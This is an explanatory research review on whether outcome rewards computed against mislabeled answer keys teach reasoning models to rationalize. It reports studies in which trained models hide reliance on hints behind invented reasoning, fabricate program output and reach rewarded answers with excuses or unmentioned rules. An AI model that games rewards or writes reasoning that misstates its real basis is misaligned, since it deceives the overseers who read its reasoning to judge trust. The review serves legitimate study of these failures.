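# Do outcome rewards on mislabeled data teach language models to rationalize the expected answer?

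## Wrong answer keys and what counts as rationalizing

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Developers train them largely on problems with stored answers: the model attempts a problem, and a program rewards it if its final answer matches the stored one. This method depends on the stored answer being right. For example, a triangle with a base of 8 and a height of 6 has an area of 24. If the answer key lists 48 because whoever compiled it forgot to halve the product, the program rewards only attempts that end in 48, whatever working the model wrote. The two areas come from a real case in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic (2026) described in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. The base and height are illustrative.

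A model that trains on enough such problems might just learn some incorrect geometry. It might also learn to argue for whatever answer the grader is likely to mark correct, which would be much worse because people read a model's written reasoning to judge whether to trust its answers. The two outcomes are easy to confuse because in both cases the model writes an argument that ends in 48.

### Grading the answer alone

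The stored answer is the label, and a problem with a wrong label is mislabeled. The reward is an outcome reward, meaning that it depends only on the final answer. Training on outcome rewards computed by an automatic check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant recipe for mathematical reasoning in the later stages of training.

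Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe the usual procedure. For each problem, the model produces a group of attempts, or rollouts (16 in their experiments), each consisting of a chain of thought (the written reasoning) and a final answer. The program gives 1 to a rollout whose answer matches the label and 0 to any other. The training algorithm then makes rollouts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, by an amount that depends on their distance from the average. If 13 of the 16 rollouts on the triangle problem end in 24 and three end in the labeled answer, 48, the update reinforces those three. It reinforces every word of their chains of thought, whether the model reached 48 through an arithmetic slip or an elaborate excuse, and by the same amount in either case.

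A "verifiable" reward can still be wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* describes the checking program as "not a mathematical oracle". The program extracts an answer from the text, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the label. A correct answer can therefore score zero either because the label is wrong or because the comparison is faulty, for example when the program cannot match "24 square units" to "24". Zhu and Kang regard faulty comparisons as engineering problems that developers can often fix, and wrong labels as the lasting difficulty.

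Even with correct labels, a reward is weak evidence that the reasoning was sound. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human checkers reviewed models' solutions to 146 olympiad-style problems. The models got 117 answers right, but only 49.6% of those rested on sound reasoning. When the label is wrong, as in the triangle example, a correct derivation that states the answer it reaches can never earn the reward, so every rewarded rollout has a fault either in the reasoning or in the step from the reasoning to the answer.

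In ordinary RLVR, the prompt describes the triangle but doesn't include the label, 48. The label affects the model only through the reward, after the attempt is over. Unless the model has encountered the problem elsewhere or has already learned to guess at answer keys, the first rollout to end in 48 gets there through a slip or an odd reading of the question. The model has a favoured answer that could bias its reasoning only after the updates have made 48 more likely. An experiment that includes the expected answer in the prompt tests how a model responds to a hint, which is a different question.

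### How often the key is wrong

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks, which are question sets for testing models. They gave each question to several language models and inspected it by hand if at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They counted mislabeled and badly written questions separately, and the counts differ widely. Among 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they found one wrong label and 26 badly written questions. Among 300 from SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, they found three wrong labels and 27 badly written questions. In three reading-comprehension sets, four to six questions in each sample of 250 had wrong labels, while 41 to 86 were badly written. These figures are lower bounds because the method misses any wrong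 label that every model reproduces.

One of the SVAMP errors looks a lot like the triangle. The question gives 14 bags of cookies and 28 cookies in all, and asks how many bags there are. The answer key gives 2, the number of cookies in each bag.

Answer keys for harder questions contain more errors. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many subjects. Only 668 passed unchanged; the reviewers repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Those totals overstate the number of wrong labels, since some repairs changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, and an uncertain item may be sound. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first round of review, 36.8% had an invalid answer. Some wrong answers came with a supporting argument. One question asked for the acceptance rate in speculative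 decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it, when both are the same model. The rate is exactly 1, but the answer in the key was "less than 1", and the explanation cited tiny numerical differences between routines on the graphics processor. In training, a model that reached the same answer with that explanation would be rewarded.

Checks of training sets have been rougher than checks of benchmarks, which are used for testing. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports on a 200-row sample of NuminaMath-TIR, a collection of mathematics problems whose worked solutions include code. The stored answer matched the code's output in 93% of cases. This comparison can't establish whether a stored answer is correct, but if the sample is typical, the answer and the output disagree in about 4,500 of the 64,312 rows. For *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive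 Pairwise Training* (2026), auditors checked 38,272 problems from another training set, OpenMathReasoning, and discarded 11.7% of them. The most common fault was a stored "answer" that was really a description in words, followed by problems with essential information missing. Plain wrong answers were less common. Outside mathematics, Zhu and Kang had to correct 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a set of database queries.

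A wrong label can also be copied into many datasets with different names, because datasets often share sources. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced 1.45 million training problems and found that nearly all go back to 20 original sources.

Screening can miss wrong answer keys. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), the report on a model of that name for advanced science and mathematics questions, says the developers noticed incorrect and inconsistent keys in their own data. They had another language model attempt each question, and kept the question if at least one valid solution reached the stored answer. A single attempt was enough for about 80% of the dataset. But a wrong label survives this screen whenever the screening model sometimes makes the same mistake as the key, such as forgetting to halve the area of a triangle.

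These figures suggest that about one label in a hundred is wrong for simple word problems, and perhaps several in a hundred for harder training sets. The share that matters in training may be higher. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed the 250 questions, out of 502 from four physics benchmarks, on which the original graders had rejected the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The experts attributed 143 of these rejections, more than half, to errors in the benchmarks. A developer who drops the problems that a model already solves, to save computing time, will therefore raise the share of wrong labels among those that remain.

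### Five ways to arrive at 48

Suppose the model answers 48 after training. It may have made an honest mistake by multiplying 8 by 6 and not halving the result. This reasoning is wrong, but it did produce the answer.

The model may instead have remembered the answer, which requires no argument. It has seen this problem several times in training, or a copy of it in another dataset, and the wording alone is enough to trigger 48. Huang and colleagues found 36,148 training items that closely match questions from public benchmarks, so a model may recognize even a problem that its developers meant to hold back for testing.

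If the model supplies an argument anyway, it is rationalizing, which means writing reasoning to support an answer it has already settled on for other reasons. For example, it might write that the question means the parallelogram on the same base, or that the 6 is only half the height. People do this too. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) describes experiments by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, whose subjects gave plausible reasons for their choices that did not reflect how they had chosen, and suggests that language models' explanations may have a similar structure. Rationalizing does not require an intention to deceive, in people or in models. Chacón Sartori mentions, for instance, patients with brain lesions who sincerely believe the false explanations they give.

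Motivated reasoning begins earlier, while the answer is still open but the reasoner leans toward one conclusion, and that leaning determines what they pay attention to. In the classic account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguishes the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion. People with the second goal try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias lies in their search for support, because they recall some relevant memories and rules but miss others, and do not notice that a different goal would have led them to different ones. Psychologists now mostly reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the desire for a conclusion outweighs the desire for accuracy, according to the review *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*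 (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025).

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, apply the concept to language models that reason toward an outcome they already have in mind, for example by emphasizing what supports it and playing down what does not. On the triangle problem, the model might weigh two readings of the question, giving three sentences to the one that yields 48 and half a sentence to the one that yields 24. The "desired" outcome can simply be the answer that earlier rewards have made more likely, without any feeling involved. Applying the concept to models does not mean that they show the human pattern, however. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave language models the materials from four studies of political opinion, including the cues that had pushed human participants toward their party's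 position. No model's responses correlated strongly with the human ones. Those models had received no special training toward a conclusion, so the result does not settle what rewards can instil.

Finally, sycophancy means giving the answer a person seems to want instead of the one the evidence supports. For example, a student says they got 48 and asks whether that is right, and the model agrees, with or without an argument. In ordinary RLVR, the prompt doesn't indicate which answer anyone wants. If wrong labels make models sycophantic, they must do so by teaching something that applies beyond the triangle example, such as a habit of guessing what an evaluator expects.

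None of this corresponds exactly to whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. Rationalization is typically unfaithful, because the stated reasons came after the answer, but motivated reasoning can be faithful. Howe and Carroll point out that a chain of thought can record the model's reasoning perfectly and still mislead a reader if that reasoning was motivated. For example, a model might actually work through the two readings, dwell on the convenient one, and answer 48 as a result. The text would omit nothing, but the model's weighing of the readings would be biased. A test that detects only unfaithful reasoning would pass this chain of thought. A chain of thought can also be unfaithful without being biased, as when a model recalls the correct answer, 24, from memory and then writes out the textbook formula as if it had used it.

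An honest mistake is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. In the 1970s, critics of research on motivated reasoning, Kunda's field, showed that they could reinterpret every supposed case as sincere inference from prior beliefs, and Hutmacher and colleagues still list the problem as open. A model trained on many triangle problems with uncorrected answer keys may in effect have learned that area is base times height, and it will then argue for 48 without rationalizing. Kunda's account suggests a test, because it implies that the same person might justify opposite conclusions under different goals. One can keep the triangle fixed and vary the cues about which answer the grader expects. If the model has learned a false formula, it will keep deriving 48, but if it is rationalizing, its argument will change with the expected answer.

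### Three claims

To say that outcome rewards on mislabeled data teach models to rationalize is to make up to three claims, and they need different evidence.

1. The wrong answer becomes likelier on the trained problem.
2. The reasoning before it turns into a justification for it.
3. The model acquires a general habit of working out what is expected and arguing for it.

Counting answers before and after training shows whether 48 has become more likely, but not how the model reasons, since a model that can no longer halve numbers and a model that rationalizes can give the same count. Testing for rationalization requires examining the chains of thought, and preferably intervening on them, to find out whether the model reached 48 through its argument or built the argument to justify 48. Even a steep fall in test accuracy after training on bad labels is not evidence that the model rationalizes.

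The claim about a general habit requires the most evidence. Testing it takes problems that the model has not trained on, some cue to what the grader expects, and answers that follow the cue when it conflicts with the evidence. The wrong labels must also follow some pattern. If the errors in a key are random, the model cannot learn to predict them, and arguing for the expected answer earns no more reward than arguing for the right one. Real errors are probably somewhere between random and fully patterned. Zhai and colleagues found that the defects in Humanity's Last Exam have a systematic structure and do not look like uniform noise. A model could learn to anticipate errors like a missing half or a mix-up of bags and cookies, but not a mistyped digit.

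## How the reward can favour a wrong answer and its justification

Most RLVR relies on an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a close variant of it. GRPO turns each rollout's reward into an advantage, the number that sets how strongly the update reinforces that rollout:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the model attempts the triangle problem eight times and the label is 48. Seven rollouts end in 24 and one ends in 48. The rewards are seven zeros and a one, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The rollout that ends in 48 gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the others gets about −0.38. The update makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. With the correct label, the same eight rollouts would get the same advantages with the signs reversed.

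If no rollout ends in 48, every reward is zero and equals the mean, so all eight advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

| Rollouts ending in 48, out of 8 | Advantage of each 48 | Advantage of each other rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare 48 therefore gets the largest push. Part of this comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to groups whose rewards are nearly all 0 or nearly all 1 (*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, 2025). With the division, a lone 48 gets 2.65 times the push of a 48 in an evenly split group, compared with 1.75 times without it. Some developers leave the division out, in a variant called Dr. GRPO (described in *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's 2026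 review of 58 studies of reward errors). The sign of each push stays the same, so the wrong answer still gains.

### The same number for every token

The equal treatment of slips and excuses is visible in the GRPO objective, which Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, write out token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Every token in a rollout has the same advantage. Here are two rollouts that could have produced the lone 48:

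- "The area is base times height, so 8 × 6 = 48."
- "Half of 8 × 6 is 24. But the question probably means the parallelogram on this base, so the area is 48."

In the parallelogram version, even the tokens of the correct calculation get +2.65.

The same advantage changes the probability of some tokens much more than others. If the model was already 99% sure to write a token, reinforcing it makes almost no difference, whereas a token that had a 1% chance can become much more likely. The update therefore has most of its direct effect at the improbable choices. In the first rollout, the improbable choice is leaving out the half, so a model that often gets this reward is mainly learning a wrong formula. In the other, it is the "But" after a correct result and the excuse it introduces, so a model that often gets this reward is mainly learning to turn away from an answer it has just derived.

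### Labels that the model never reaches

A wrong label does this damage only if the model sometimes produces it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the model has some chance of giving it as an answer, and inactive otherwise. This distinction doesn't arise in ordinary supervised training, where the model learns to copy the stored label and every wrong label contributes to the loss.

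The label 48 is active for a model that occasionally skips the halving step. If a typing error had made the label 7,241 instead, it would almost certainly be inactive and would mainly waste computation. The boundary is a matter of degree, since a language model gives almost any string some tiny probability. The label matters when 48 turns up among the samples. If the model produces 48 one time in eight, a group of eight rollouts has about a 66% chance of including it. At one time in a hundred, the chance falls to about 8%. A label can also become more active during training, because each rewarded 48 makes the next one more likely.

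*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO with two kinds of answer, good and bad, and compares how often the checker rewards each. If the checker rewards good answers more often, accuracy climbs toward 100%. If the rates are equal, accuracy drifts. If it rewards bad answers more often, accuracy decays toward zero, which the paper calls "anti-learning". The paper built its model for a checker's overall error rates, but one can apply it to a single problem. On the triangle problem, the checker never rewards the correct answer, 24, and always rewards the wrong answer, 48, so the language model should anti-learn.

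Averaged over a whole dataset, the reward can still strongly favour correct answers. If one label in twenty is wrong, and right and wrong answers are spread evenly over the problems, right answers earn the reward 95% of the time and wrong ones at most 5%. But on the mislabeled problems, the reward favours wrong answers that match the label.

### Why correctly labeled problems can pull toward the truth

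All the problems share one set of model parameters, so an update on one problem changes the answers to others. The analysis above leaves this out because it considers the triangle problem alone. Training on correctly labeled problems about trapezoids and pyramids rewards careful geometry, and the model applies some of that care to the triangle problem.

Yang and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with half of the labels wrong. They measured accuracy by comparing the model's most common answer to each problem with the true answer. Early in training, accuracy rose at a similar pace on correctly labeled and mislabeled problems, a pattern they call "early correctness coherence". Later, accuracy on the mislabeled problems fell behind. With active wrong labels, the most common answer was right for over 60% of the problems in both groups before progress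 stalled.

They also prove a theorem about when it should occur. It tracks the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities on a mislabeled problem, here the probability of 24 divided by that of 48. The main assumptions are these:

1. At the start, the model is more likely to give the right answer than the labeled one.
2. Updates that favour right answers on correctly labeled problems also favour them, on average, on mislabeled ones. A number γ, greater than zero, measures the strength of this carry-over.
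3. The carry-over outweighs the pull of the wrong labels. If ρ is the share of mislabeled problems, and C and N are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labeled and mislabeled problems, then γ(1 − ρ)C must exceed ρN.

Given small updates and enough rollouts per problem to limit chance fluctuations, the log-ratio then rises at least in proportion to the number of training steps. The right answer becomes increasingly likely relative to the wrong one, even though it never earns a reward on that problem. A companion theorem predicts that the wrong answers take over when the share of mislabeled problems exceeds a critical value, γC ÷ (γC + N). If the advantages are equally large in both groups, this value is one half when γ is 1 and one fifth when γ is 0.25.

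The proof covers only the early phase of training, which fits the later divergence in the experiment. It also works with averages. Suppose a key omits the half in every triangle problem but is right about everything else. The overall share of wrong labels might be 2%, far below any plausible threshold, yet all the triangle problems would push in the same direction, and the correctly labeled problems best placed to push back would be missing. The theorem offers little comfort there. (Yang and colleagues went on to use early coherence to correct labels during training, a method that belongs with the consistency checks.)

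### What the reward does to sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, extend the argument from answers to reasoning, and their conclusion is reassuring when the labels are correct. They assume that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. They call this the Logic Prior because they expect a model to have acquired it in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text.

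Let *a* be the chance that a rollout earns the reward if its reasoning is sound, *b* the chance if it is unsound, and *s* the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. With a large group, the expected advantages are:

- sound reasoning: (1 − s)(a − b) ÷ standard deviation
- unsound reasoning: −s(a − b) ÷ standard deviation

As long as *a* is greater than *b*, sound reasoning has a positive expected advantage and becomes more common, even though nobody grades it. For example, if half of the rollouts use sound reasoning, with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the expected advantage is +0.8 for those rollouts and −0.8 for the rest.

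Wen and colleagues define the reward as a correct answer, but their algebra needs only the gap between *a* and *b*, so it can also be applied to a wrong label. In the triangle problem, a rollout with a sound derivation ends in 48 only if the model then departs from its own result. Suppose that happens 1% of the time, while 30% of rollouts with unsound reasoning end in 48 because forgetting to halve is an easy slip. If half of the rollouts still contain sound reasoning, the expected advantages are −0.4 for sound reasoning and +0.4 for unsound reasoning, so the mechanism that promotes sound reasoning under a correct label now discourages it.

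That is the typical case, but there are two others. If the model has memorized 48 and gives it regardless of its reasoning, *a* equals *b*, both expected advantages are zero, and the reward favours neither good nor bad reasoning. If the model almost never slips but sometimes overrides a correct result, *a* could exceed *b*. The reward would then favour a flawless derivation of 24 followed by a final answer of 48, an error that grading only the derivation would miss.

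Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the Logic Prior can fail, for example when a model has learned false beliefs in pretraining that happen to lead to rewarded answers. Even with correct labels, the pressure on reasoning is weaker than the pressure on answers. They repeated a published training run on a 32-billion-parameter model and had another language model judge the reasoning. After 400 steps, the model answered many of the training questions correctly almost every time, but on the median one of these questions, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers. By then these questions provided little training signal, because when all eight answers in a group are correct, their advantages are all zero.

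Ding and colleagues found a similar level of flawed reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter model, but no improvement. Throughout training, about 30% of the model's correct rollouts contained a flawed step. The two teams used different models and judges, so their disagreement about the trend may not mean much. Both results make it hard to believe that outcome rewards alone will fix a model's reasoning.

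### Which route to 48 gains as models improve

The model can reach 48 by making a slip, by recalling the number, or by forcing the last step after a correct derivation. These routes differ in how often the model takes them and in whether taking them lowers its reward on other problems.

The best evidence that models use recall comes from correctly labeled problems. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined right answers that a 4-billion-parameter model had reached through unsound reasoning. In some solutions, the argument got stuck and then the right expression appeared without being derived, which they call a Miracle Step. To find out where the expression came from, they had the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with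 Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of flawed solution. After considering easy problems and lucky guesses as explanations, they concluded that memorization from pretraining probably contributes. A model trained on a web page that gave 48 for the triangle could reach a wrong label in the same way.

On 32 questions that the small model had only ever got right through flawed reasoning, stronger models of the time took fewer shortcuts but still took some. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 cases, and the smaller o4-mini's in 12 of 25.

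As a model makes fewer honest mistakes, a growing share of the reward on mislabeled problems should go to rollouts in which it had already written the right answer. This is an inference from arithmetic, not a measured result. If a weak model forgets to halve in one rollout out of ten and forces the last step in one out of a thousand, about 99% of its 48s are slips, so the reward mostly reinforces the slip. A stronger model might forget to halve only once in ten thousand rollouts. If it still forces the last step once in a thousand, ten out of every eleven of its 48s come after a correct derivation.

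Correctly labeled problems have the same effect. A model that stops halving loses reward on every triangle problem with a correct label, so training suppresses that error. But writing 48 on this one problem, from memory or by forcing the last step, doesn't reduce the model's reward on any other problem.

A rollout could earn the same reward without an excuse. It could read "the area is 24, so the answer is 48", or state that the key is probably wrong and then answer 48. The model probably adds an excuse because it learned from human writing, in which conclusions usually follow from what comes before them. A final answer of 48 is very improbable after "the area is 24", but much less so after "but the question probably means the parallelogram". Rollouts with an excuse therefore reach 48 more often and earn more of the reward. This advantage should shrink once the model has memorized 48 and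 can produce it without an excuse.

However, a strong model may give 48 so rarely that the label has no effect in practice. If it gives 48 in one rollout in a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts will include a 48. Better models should therefore be affected by fewer wrong labels, but when a label does affect training, the reasoning before the wrong answer should more often be a rationalization than a mistake.

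### Errors a model can predict

All this concerns problems in the training set. A general habit also requires wrong labels that the model can predict on new problems.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, separate random reward errors from systematic ones. An error is random if the chance of misgrading depends only on whether the answer is truly correct, and systematic if it also depends on the problem or the response. Gupta and Joshi add that a model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. A mislabeled problem doesn't fit neatly into either category. The error is consistent within that problem, since 48 earns the reward every time, but the wrong labels in a dataset may have nothing in common. In that case a model can memorize them one by one, but what it memorizes doesn't help on other problems.

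Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, observed this in very small models. They trained a four-layer network to add four-digit numbers, with 5% of the sums replaced by random wrong ones. At first the network gave the correct sums even for the corrupted examples. It memorized the wrong answers only later, and it remained nearly perfect on new sums. When they read out the network's intermediate layers on corrupted examples, they found the correct leading digit about half the time just before the last layers replaced it with the memorized one. The network had kept the rule and added exceptions to it. This resembles a model that derives 24 and then answers 48, but it is suggestive at best for RLVR, because these small models were trained to copy answers without writing any reasoning.

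An outcome reward favours learning a wrong answer only if a cue predicts where the answer key is wrong, or if the key is wrong more often than right. Suppose the key omits the half from the area formula in one triangle problem out of ten, and nothing distinguishes those problems from the rest. A model that always halves earns the reward 90% of the time, and one that never halves earns it 10% of the time, so the reward favours the correct method. If the faulty problems instead all come from one source with a distinctive layout, a model that halves everywhere except on that layout earns the reward every time.

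Egashira and colleagues tested predictable errors directly. They trained two models on sums of decimal numbers and generated new problems throughout, so memorizing answers was useless. Random misgrading slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Systematic errors that rewarded wrong answers did lasting harm. In one run, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain margin of the true one, and the models stopped improving early. Allowing the margin on one side only was the closest their study came to an answer key that always leaves out the half. This made the outcome worse, although the checker accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the models toward consistently over- or underestimating.

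In another run, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker, according to Gupta and Joshi. The model wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output, as if it had run the program, although the reward depended only on the word "python".

How common a behaviour was before training also mattered. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as the trigger. Among phrases that went with wrong answers, those that were common at the start led to collapse, while rare ones tended to fade. If that carries over to wrong labels, a habit of forcing the last step on every problem should disappear in a mostly clean dataset, because it is rare and usually lowers the reward, a penalty that does not apply to a habit tied to a cue.

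Singhal and Kumar show in *Believe it or Not* that a model that has learned to rely on a cue can make up reasoning for its answers. They used GRPO to train a one-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions whose prompts contained hints to the answer. The model reached 98% accuracy with the hints and 38% without them, yet it never mentioned the hints and wrote plausible reasoning instead. But they set out to produce that behaviour, and a model in ordinary RLVR, with no hint in the prompt, would have to discover the cue for itself.

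### Leftover text that looks like an excuse

A strange justification before a wrong answer may have played no part in producing that answer. The update reinforces every token of a rewarded rollout, including text that contributed nothing. Some researchers call such text vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function.

In the triangle example, the first rollout to end in 48 might happen to include a remark about parallelograms. The update would then make both the remark and the answer more likely. After a few more passes, the model would have memorized 48 and could give it without any reasoning, but the remark would remain because no reward depends on removing it. It would only be left over from the first rewarded rollout, though a reader would see it as an excuse for 48.

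This could explain a result in *Do models say what they learn?* The study, which its researchers describe as incomplete, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide on loan applications under simple hidden rules, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide by nationality but rarely mentioned it. A rollout that approved a Canadian earned the reward whatever reasons it gave, so the update would have reinforced talk of income or credit history along with the decision. The result can be called rationalization, but training could have produced it by leaving the model's usual way of discussing loans in place, without teaching it to defend a decision.

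There is broader evidence that outcome rewards can produce reasoning that has little effect on the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's chain of thought short at successive points, made it answer immediately, and measured how much its probability of giving the original answer changed. If that answer is already likely after the first few words, the rest of the reasoning made little difference. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of task. On 19 of them the reasoning mattered less after training than before, and on 18 it had almost no effect on the answer after training. On the tasks where the reasoning had become both unimportant and uninformative, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

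Yu and colleagues interpret such reasoning as either an after-the-fact explanation or an incidental by-product of training. Their measure can't distinguish the two, because in both cases the answer stays the same when the reasoning is removed. Varying the expected answer might distinguish them. An after-the-fact explanation should disappear when the model's own derivation already gives the expected answer, whereas a by-product should stay much the same. If the remark about parallelograms is a by-product, for example, it might appear even on triangles where the answer key is right.

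## Experiments with corrupted answer keys

Several teams have replaced the correct labels in a set of problems with wrong ones, trained a model on them with RLVR, and measured how well it then solves other problems. In the best-known early result, some models improved a great deal. Later studies have found other explanations for much of that improvement, but they still disagree about how much harm a moderate share of wrong labels does.

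### Large gains from wrong labels

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with several kinds of reward. To make wrong labels, they labeled each training problem with the model's most common answer and kept only the problems where that answer was wrong. A response then earned the reward only if it ended in the same wrong answer. They tested the trained models on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

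| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct label | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Chance (a coin flip for each response) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Training only on wrong labels produced over 80% of the gain from training on correct ones, most of it within the first 50 steps. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse.

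Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why a wrong label might help. Many wrong labels are close to the right answers, so the reward reinforces mostly correct reasoning. On the triangle problem, a solution that ends in 48 still uses the right base and height and multiplies them correctly. A wrong label may also work like the reward for boxing an answer, because a response can't match any label unless it gives its answer in a form the program can read.

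They also found a behavior that flawed rewards could amplify. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 included a short Python program with made-up output, because the model could not run code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on wrong labels raised the share of answers with such programs to around 90%, as did training with the other flawed rewards.

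To test this explanation, the researchers withheld the reward from any response that contained the word "python". Rewarding boxed answers then stopped helping, as they had predicted. But wrong labels still produced the same gain on MATH-500 and a smaller one on harder contests, so the Python habit can't be the whole explanation. The habit also helps only where it is already associated with correct answers. Rewarding the word "python" alone raised the accuracy of the Qwen2.5-Math models, whereas a similar reward in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment drove accuracy almost to zero.

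The version presented at ICML 2026, also called *Spurious Rewards*, is more cautious. Its abstract illustrates the effect with random rewards, omits the gain from wrong labels, and warns that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in ability. The paper attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping, the rule by which GRPO limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example. If the limit is 20% either way, a token that starts at 85% can reach the lower limit but not the upper one, which would be 102%. Below the lower limit, GRPO stops applying downward pushes but still applies upward ones. Random pushes should otherwise cancel out, so this leaves a slight upward bias for tokens that were already very likely. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped training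 on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Neither account explains much about wrong labels, which reward the same answer every time.

### Memorized test problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and had them continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly without having the full question. Llama3.1-8B reproduced the text for 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a version of another benchmark, LiveMathBench, released after the Qwen model, Qwen reproduced the missing text for none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

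An initial score of 49.4% seems low if the model had memorized so many answers. Part of the reason is the chat format used in the training runs. Before those runs, the model did much better on bare questions than on questions wrapped in that format. Much of the apparent gain from flawed rewards brought the model back to the accuracy it already had on bare questions.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the experiment on problems that no model could have memorized. They generated random arithmetic expressions that took five or ten steps to evaluate, trained on 700 of each kind, and tested on another 300. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards, which gave partial credit for near misses. It made small, unstable gains on the five-step problems when trained on wrong labels taken from its own most common errors, and these gains faded on the ten-step problems. Performance collapsed when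 the researchers inverted the reward so that worse answers earned more.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for evidence that a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model trained on flawed rewards was recalling memorized answers. They measured perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a model. As training on wrong labels continued, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to Qwen, while the full text of question and answer became less so. In Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. The researchers also copied internal activity from the trained Qwen model into the untrained one, layer by layer. This restored many of the answers that training had made correct, and layers 18 to 20 appeared to be decisive. The same procedure had almost no effect in Llama. Strengthening or weakening particular units in those Qwen layers could raise or lower the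 model's accuracy on the benchmarks it had memorized.

Yan and colleagues conclude that the training switched the model from working out answers to looking them up. But in these tests they treated every question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked. The model may have improved on some of them for other reasons, such as tidier formatting, which is their explanation for a small gain on LiveMathBench.

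If they are right, training on wrong answers made the model better at recalling correct ones. A solution written to fit a recalled answer is unfaithful, but the model is not arguing for the wrong answer it was trained on. Flawed rewards might therefore weaken the connection between reasoning and answers without teaching the model to defend errors.

### Removing the labels that were right after all

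Zhu and Kang re-examined the wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognize the right answer in a different notation. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the "wrong" labels with these lists using a program and then a second model, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems with labels that were actually wrong.

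Qwen2.5-Math-7B was less accurate when trained on the cleaned set of wrong labels than when trained on correct ones. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500, 10 points lower on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, and 8.5 points lower on problems from the easier AMC. Rewarding the model just for boxing an answer worked at least as well as training it on the wrong labels.

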